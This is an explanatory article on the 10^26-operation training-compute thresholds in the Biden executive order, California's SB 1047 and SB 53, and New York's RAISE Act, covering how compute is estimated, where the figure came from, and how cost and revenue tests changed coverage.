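# The 10^26-operation training thresholds in US law and how frontier AI passed them

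## What a training threshold measures and what it triggers

A training threshold applies legal rules to an AI model based on how much computation its developer used to train it. In US law the usual figure is 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order on AI introduced that figure in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. California reused it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. New York has since adopted it too, while the European Union's AI Act has a lower figure, 10^25. Developers who exceed 10^26 may still train the model, but they take on duties, mostly disclosure and documentation.

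### Operations, totals and rates

An operation is a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The chips that train AI mostly work on numbers in floating-point form, a digital version of scientific notation, so engineers speak of floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

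That total is easily confused with the speed of the hardware, which engineers give in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers a few years ago, which can do up to 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, the chip would do a total of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The 10^26 threshold is also a total, and a single A100 at full speed would need about 10,000 years to reach it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American figure.

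### Two ways to estimate the total

For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut text before training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. When the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. A backward pass then uses the prediction error to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding four more. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), likewise multiplies the forward pass by three. It leaves out the attention step, which typically took less than 10% of the total computation in the models it covers, so the estimate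 is slightly low.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1% short of the threshold.

Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" designs, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, a model in the compute table of *UberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times higher, well above the EU's threshold.

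Deciding which training to count is harder. After pre-training, the first large pass over text, developers do post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps for reinforcement learning. The model generates text (one forward pass), a reference copy scores it (another forward pass), and an ordinary training update follows. By the arithmetic above, these steps take roughly ten operations per parameter for each generated token. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model ran reinforcement learning over a trillion generated tokens, this would add 5 × 10^24 operations and bring the model's total above 10^26.

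In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language-type model of any size. That advice is now out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission on which Heim also worked, recommends counting by default every computation that directly contributes to changing the finished model's parameters.

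The other method starts from the hardware and needs no knowledge of the model:

training operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculates how long 10^26 operations would take on the Nvidia H100, the A100's successor. The H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Clark assumes 40% utilization, so one chip does 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would need about 90 days.

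Each of those inputs can make the estimate wrong. The H100's data sheet lists nearly double the speed Clark uses, because it counts a shortcut that training generally can't use. If the cluster ran at 30% utilization, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the same 90 days, well below the threshold. Developers can check such details in their logs, but outsiders usually have to guess. The EU accepts either method as long as the developer records how it arrived at its figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

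### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers have said little about why they chose their numbers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that the EU and the US chose different thresholds without explaining either in detail. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for the metric itself, but their paper came out about seven months after the executive order, so it is better evidence of why the choice was defensible than of how it was made.

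Their argument depends largely on timing. A developer decides how many parameters and tokens to use before training starts, and it has reason to plan the total carefully because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. The government can therefore get notice of a run before it begins or while it is under way. Nobody can test what a model can do until there is a model, or know how many people will use it until it is on the market. Outsiders can also check the amount of computation to some degree, because a cloud company can see how many chip-hours a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model.

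Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small developers. At $2 per chip-hour, Clark's 34.7 million hours for 10^26 operations come to about $69 million, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs. For 10^25, the figures are about $7 million and $10 million. In 2024 a university group or a start-up could be fairly sure that a rule set at 10^26 would not apply to them. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. Two of the state laws add a test in dollars. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act covers only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, along with models distilled from them (trained on their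 outputs).

Training compute is linked to danger, but indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it malfunctions. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn go further, arguing that any such threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and that it may tempt developers to stop training just below it.

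Heim and Koessler's answer is to use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out the few models worth a closer look. Regulators would then base the required precautions on tests of those models. The objection is much weaker against a filter than against a ban, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and an evaluation, but this approach doesn't address the models that the filter misses.

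### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

A reporting threshold is a level of training compute above which a developer must disclose or document something but may go on training. The executive order set such a threshold, above which companies had to notify the government of their training plans, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. SB 53 has a similar purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as meant to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. That evidence comes only from developers who cross the threshold, so a reporting rule starts to work when a company trains past it.

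None of the 10^26 rules in US law is a compute cap, meaning a level of training compute that no one may exceed. The idea of limits gained support in late 2026, but in other forms. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much compute a company uses to make its AI more capable, which would limit the company's overall effort but not the size of any single training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on loss. As Kaplan (2026) summarizes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

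For either kind of rule, it helps to know the headroom, which is the gap between the threshold and the largest existing training run. Headroom can be stated as a ratio or as the time until a run crosses the threshold. If the largest run so far took 2 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^26 has fivefold headroom. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, fivefold headroom lasts roughly 14 months and tenfold headroom about 20.

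### Outgrown and undercut

People who say that AI has overtaken a compute threshold may mean either of two things.

Training runs have grown past the threshold. Once the first model crosses it, others follow, and a rule written for a handful of exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. This has already happened at lower levels. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 21 models released in 2022 that were trained with more than 10^23 operations, and 42 released in 2023. They also calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute grew fourfold a year. In later projections, the research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators who rely on such thresholds must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

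The other meaning is that developers can reach frontier capability, meaning performance among the best of its time, without using that much compute. The main cause is rising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If efficiency triples, a developer can match a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations with one that takes 10^26, and a rule that applies only above 10^26 will cover the old model but not the new one. Changes in training methods also contribute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and lists methods that have since taken over part of pre-training's role, including distillation and reasoning-focused post-training. Some models also perform better when they use extra computation to answer a question, and that computation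 is not training compute.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained below the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records.

An outgrown threshold covers too many models, which is a reason to raise it, while an undercut one misses models that matter, which is a reason to lower it. A threshold can have both problems at once.

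### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

Dates for the executive order and for the California and New York laws follow Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs the executive order with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25, enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
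- **January 2025:** The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework uses 10^26 to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note.
- **January 2025:** President Trump rescinds the 2023 executive order.
- **9 July 2025:** Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announces amendments that turn SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies.
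- **By September 2025:** Outside estimates put several models above 10^26.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's RAISE Act becomes law, to take effect in January 2027.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **October 2026:** AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted frontier AI laws.
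- **18 November 2026:** California releases its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- **4 December 2026:** Anthropic discloses that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations.

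## How the 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of the order told federal agencies to write guidance or carry out studies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster, a group of connected machines that can work on one training run.

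The order's numbers, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones. The Secretary had to define which models and clusters the reporting rules would cover, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce then had to update those conditions regularly.

### The interim tests

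The main test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Some chips can also do AI arithmetic with integers, which are whole numbers. The order counted both kinds of operation, so a developer couldn't get under the threshold by switching number formats.

For models trained mainly on DNA, protein or other biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. On Clark's assumptions about chips and prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The order contains no explanation of this number either, though the first danger on its list is a model that helps non-experts make biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

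The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, whether or not anyone had trained a large model on them. It covered machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Unlike the thresholds for models, which count total operations, this one is a rate. A cluster running at that peak would do 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% utilization, it would take about a month.

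*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, equates the order's cluster threshold with about 50,000 H100 chips working in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure uses the top speed on the chip's data sheet, which assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the threshold is about 100,000 chips.

The order also applied the 10^26 threshold to foreign customers of US cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose rules under which these companies would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, this meant any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above.

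These tests did not quite match the reporting duties attached to them. The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined partly by their capabilities. Such models had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, a TIME article, that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said experts did not know how to identify such models.

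Morrison Foerster's lawyers thought the order probably treated any model over a compute threshold as a dual-use foundation model automatically. That reading is plausible for large language models but awkward for biological ones. A biological model with 5 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of sequence data would pass 10^23 operations but have too few parameters to meet the definition.

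### What companies had to report

Developers had to describe their training activities and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them from theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

The third subject was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software vulnerabilities, used software tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy itself. They also had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks. Cluster owners only had to report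 each cluster's location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before training or releasing a model. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told CNBC that the reports would let the government judge whether companies' precautions were enough, but the order did not specify what would happen if they were not. Henshall found that experts disagreed about what would happen in that case. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it "totally unclear", while the economist Samuel Hammond expected the government to step in and perhaps order a company to delete a dangerous model.

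The order's legal basis limited how far it could go, because a president can't impose duties on private companies by executive order without a power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defense. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of whether US industry can support the country's defense.

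Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the act to compel disclosure was already "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court. He doubted that anyone would sue, because nearly all the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily. Using the act to block an unsafe model would have been harder to defend.

Commerce later gave its own justification in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know how many US companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. This argument fits the wording of the act better than a general concern about AI safety would, and under it, safety tests provide information about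 a defense supplier.

### When the duty began

The order required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model to report "on an ongoing basis", and the reports had to include "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training. A company with firm plans for a run above 10^26 operations was therefore subject to this duty before the run started. Some press coverage tied the duty to a model's release instead. Scientific American, for example, reported that developers would have to share safety data and training information before they made future large models public.

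The reporting duty is better read as starting before a model is finished, because otherwise the order's words about intent and planned activities would have almost no effect. Commerce also understood the order this way. The wording is not entirely consistent, though, since the compute test refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which on its own would mean a finished model.

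The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting requirement, so no company had to report on the day Biden signed it. Commerce imposed the requirement on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the recipients as "select companies". A press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a pilot.

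A company could have owed the government a report at any time from late January 2024 until President Trump revoked the order a year later, even if it had not finished training a model above 10^26 operations. Commerce collected information through the survey, but whether any company used it to disclose a run above 10^26 operations is not public. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense.

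### Why 10^26

The government did not explain in the order or the 2024 proposal how it derived the number. The most direct evidence comes from a White House briefing before the order came out, where a Biden administration official said the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading ones. Henshall got this account second-hand from Scharre, who attended the briefing. It fits the estimates of the time. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, then the most capable public model, took about a fifth as many operations as the threshold.

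A second official comment is less useful because it doesn't explain why the order set the threshold at 10^26. According to Morrison Foerster, a White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US". Taken literally, this contradicts the order, which exempted every model below the thresholds. The spokesperson may have meant only that the rules applied to future models and that the government could enforce them.

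Six weeks before the order, Alstott (2023) cited the same number to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, he said the government could require strict security from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Jeff Alstott was a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House.

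In testimony in April 2023, RAND's president proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The example given for a training run was 10^27 "bit operations", a unit the testimony does not define. If it counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers involved, 10^27 bit operations in 16-bit arithmetic is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, fairly close to the later threshold.

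Some evidence suggests that RAND's ideas went directly into the order. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites a Politico report that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the letter, was the committee's senior Republican and a fierce critic of the order, and he overstated part of his case by claiming that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. One of them was an independent assessment, modeled on federal reviews of rocket launches, that could hold back an unsafe model. The order required developers to disclose test results but created no power to hold back a model.

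RAND is thus the most likely source of the number, though no public document shows who put it in the order. Alstott and the official at the briefing both described the threshold relative to existing models, and neither suggested that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. If the drafters wanted a round power of ten that would exclude GPT-4 but cover its successors, they had little choice but 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 would have been about fifty times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

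Within days of the order, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in TIME that developers might look for ways to get similar performance from less computation, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster's lawyers expected the same, citing Nvidia's response to US export limits on advanced chips. Nvidia designed a line of chips that fell just below the limit, and the government then changed the rules.

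### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union set a lower threshold than the US order, 10^25 operations, and attached heavier duties to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above that level counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the estimate for GPT-4 was right, the leading models had already passed the European threshold when the EU adopted it, but not the American one.

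Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that this tenfold difference would greatly change how many firms each rule covered. Very few companies had probably spent the $100 million or so that a training run at the American threshold would cost, but many had spent more than the $10 million needed to reach the European one. Clark guessed that these included the French company Mistral, with its Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when drafting the law.

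The argument depends on how many developers have budgets between those two figures, and Clark gave an informed impression of this, not a count. The cost estimates are also rough. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on the older A100 chip before any allowance for failures, about 70% more than on the H100. But an error of that size is small compared with a tenfold gap, so it doesn't change the basic point that in 2024 the American threshold covered at most a handful of very rich companies, while the European one reached a second tier of developers.

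### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to replace the January survey, a one-time request for information, with a permanent system run by its Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule would have applied to companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States.

Commerce's proposal kept the 10^26-operation threshold for models and left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey. It changed the cluster test more, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the machines to be in a single data center. It also ruled out the data-sheet shortcut for calculating a cluster's peak speed.

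Under the definitions, a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the standard formula for training compute. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, which was broader than Heim and Koessler recommended that year. But the rule applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations and did not specify whether to add together successive runs on the same model. A developer that used 9.9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning might have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold.

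The schedule confirmed that the duty began with planning. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have to notify the bureau of any covered run or cluster it planned for the following six months. The government would therefore normally hear of a run three to six months before it started, provided the company had decided on it by then.

The first notice could be a short email. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter, but could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

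Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The estimate covers cluster owners as well as developers, so readers can't tell from it how many companies had trained a model above 10^26 operations. The lower bound of zero seems odd, since Commerce had already surveyed the industry, but it may have wanted to keep the answers confidential. Commerce cited Rahman, Owen and You's public count of large models to support its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

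The department expected more companies to cross the thresholds over the next few years, and noted that the Secretary could limit the increase by updating them. It accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. Two months later, Trump revoked the order behind the rule, with the stopgap figure of 10^26 still in place. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the revocation as part of a broader policy of deregulation.

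## How California reused the number in SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, about three months after the executive order, and used the order's 10^26 threshold. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Wiener wrote a narrower one, SB 53, for the next session. Both bills count "integer or floating-point operations", as the order did, and SB 1047 also copied most of the order's definition of a large computing cluster. But California added other tests to the threshold and kept changing them, and in many cases which models the bills covered depended on those tests.

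### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models" and would have required much more of their developers than the reports in the executive order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), sets out the June 2024 version. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

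Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30% for repeat violations. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

A developer just above the threshold could have been banned from releasing its product, so the definition of a covered model mattered more than it had in the executive order.

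### From a performance test to a cost test

Under the original bill, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", if it was likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), or if it fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

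Wiener gave a fuller reason for the number than the federal government had. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he said that the largest models had used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in them but some warning signs that much larger models might have them. He argued that developers should therefore start testing for these capabilities once they went past 10^26, which was more than anyone had used. This is a good argument for a threshold somewhat above the existing models, but it would support 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 about as well. The exact figure was probably chosen to match the executive order, which the committee noted used the same number.

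The bill included a performance test to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. By 16 April, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had dropped the words "in 2024" from its compute test, where the Judiciary Committee called them a drafting leftover, but kept them in the performance test. That test now covered any model trained with enough compute that it should match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The effective compute threshold would therefore have fallen every year as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled by 2026, for example, the bill would have covered a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

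It would have been hard to apply, though. Developers had to know before training whether the safeguards applied, so a developer would have had to predict the scores of a model it had not yet built. It would then have had to compare them with the scores of a hypothetical model, because no known model had yet passed 10^26. Wiener conceded in his statement that performance on any individual task is less predictable than average performance. The Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition offered "little to no certainty" in practice and predicted that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year.

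By June the bill had replaced the performance test with a cost test. The April version covered a model that met either of its two tests, but the June version covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

### How the cost and compute tests drift apart

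When a model has to pass two tests, the stricter one sets the real threshold, and the price of computing determines which one is stricter.

Clark's 2024 estimate of $69 million for 10^26 operations gives a rough idea. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. On these figures the cost test was already the stricter one in 2024, and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have escaped the bill. The gap then widens if the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite:

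| | 2024 | 2.1 years later | 4.2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^26 operations | $69 million | $35 million | $17 million |
| Operations that $100 million buys | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 |

After about four years, the bill's effective compute threshold would have been nearly six times the stated one. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the effective threshold a little more.

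Raising the assumed price from Clark's $2 per chip-hour to $3 brings the cost of 10^26 operations to $104 million, which makes the compute test stricter than the cost test. Supporters of the bill wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models above 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million to train. That fits Clark's estimate only if the allowance for failed runs is included.

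The performance test would therefore have covered smaller models as algorithms improved. Under the cost test, better chips would instead have allowed developers to train increasingly large models without being covered. The Assembly committee presented the switch to a cost test as reassurance for start-ups. The change did protect them, but it also removed the bill's only automatic adjustment for rising algorithmic efficiency.

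### Fine-tuning and the planned handover

SB 1047 also defined when a modified model counted as a new one, which mattered most for models that anyone can download and change. The June version of the bill set the threshold at 25% of the compute used to train the original, and the committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two rules are close for an original trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the old rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning before the model counted as new. A company that fine-tuned a covered model past the threshold would have taken over the developer's duties, which otherwise stayed with the original developer.

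The Assembly committee doubted that its own number made sense. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is about 65 million times the second. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because a change in behavior isn't necessarily a gain in dangerous capability. Still, someone else could have altered a model a great deal while its original developer remained responsible for it.

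Another weakness of the fine-tuning rule was that it applied only to models that were already covered. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The developer could have argued that the initial training was too small to make the model covered, and that the fine-tuning rule therefore did not apply.

From January 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set both compute thresholds by regulation and updated them every year. If it missed that date, 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would have stayed in force. The committee saw possible reasons to lower or raise the thresholds. Models trained with 10^25 operations might become dangerous as data and designs improved, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, leaving the Division with too much paperwork about ordinary models.

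In practice, the Division could have raised the compute threshold much more easily than lowered it, because only the legislature could change the $100 million cost minimum. On Clark's figures, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations cost about $35 million, so lowering the threshold to that level would not have covered any more models. The committee anticipated this problem, noting that the legislature might have to act again if 10^26 operations became cheap and such models proved dangerous.

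### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold from SB 1047 but drops the cost test. Its final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use, and adaptable to many different tasks. SB 53 has no performance test, so a model below the threshold is outside the definition however capable it is.

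The law is clearer than its predecessors about what counts toward the total. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. This closes the gap in Commerce's proposed rule. A model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning is over the threshold, because the total is 1.04 × 10^26. A model can also cross the threshold after its first release if the developer keeps training it.

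The law does not mention computation used to train a different model, so when a small model is distilled from a very large one, probably only the small model's own training counts.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. Because intention counts, a company can become a frontier developer at the start of a run, before the total passes 10^26. The definition also seems to exclude companies that adapt other people's models. A firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 has not itself used enough computing to qualify. Industry groups still asked for a clear statement that the original developer's duties end when an unrelated company substantially changes the model, but the final text does not contain one.

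### The revenue test

When SB 53 became a transparency bill in early July 2025, whether a developer had to comply depended only on training compute. Anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or had begun to, was a "large developer". The duties also covered that developer's other foundation models, including smaller ones, although it could exclude some from its safety protocol if it explained how.

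The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the amendments that added the revenue test. To spare start-ups, the amendments counted a company as a large developer only if it also had more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested in its own transparency proposal. The committee said it was responding to an expert working group that Newsom had set up after the veto. The group had concluded that training compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

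That is an odd reading of the group's advice, because the group had also warned against tests based on developer size. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted this warning to the legislature in September and argued that the bill should focus on the model's risk. Their argument has some force against the revenue test. But if a small company trained a risky model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover it even without the revenue test. Covering it would require a lower compute threshold or a capability test.

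The same committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists late changes made in response to opponents. They included raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. In the July version, a start-up below the revenue figure had no duties, but in the final law every developer above 10^26 operations has some duties, and those above the revenue figure have more.

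The law counts gross revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates (companies under common control), so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Because revenue doesn't depend on chip prices, SB 53 avoids the drift in SB 1047. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers cross the fixed 10^26 threshold, but they fall in the lighter tier.

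### Who has to do what

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

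| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new frontier model released | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
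| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Models used inside the company | No regular reports | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
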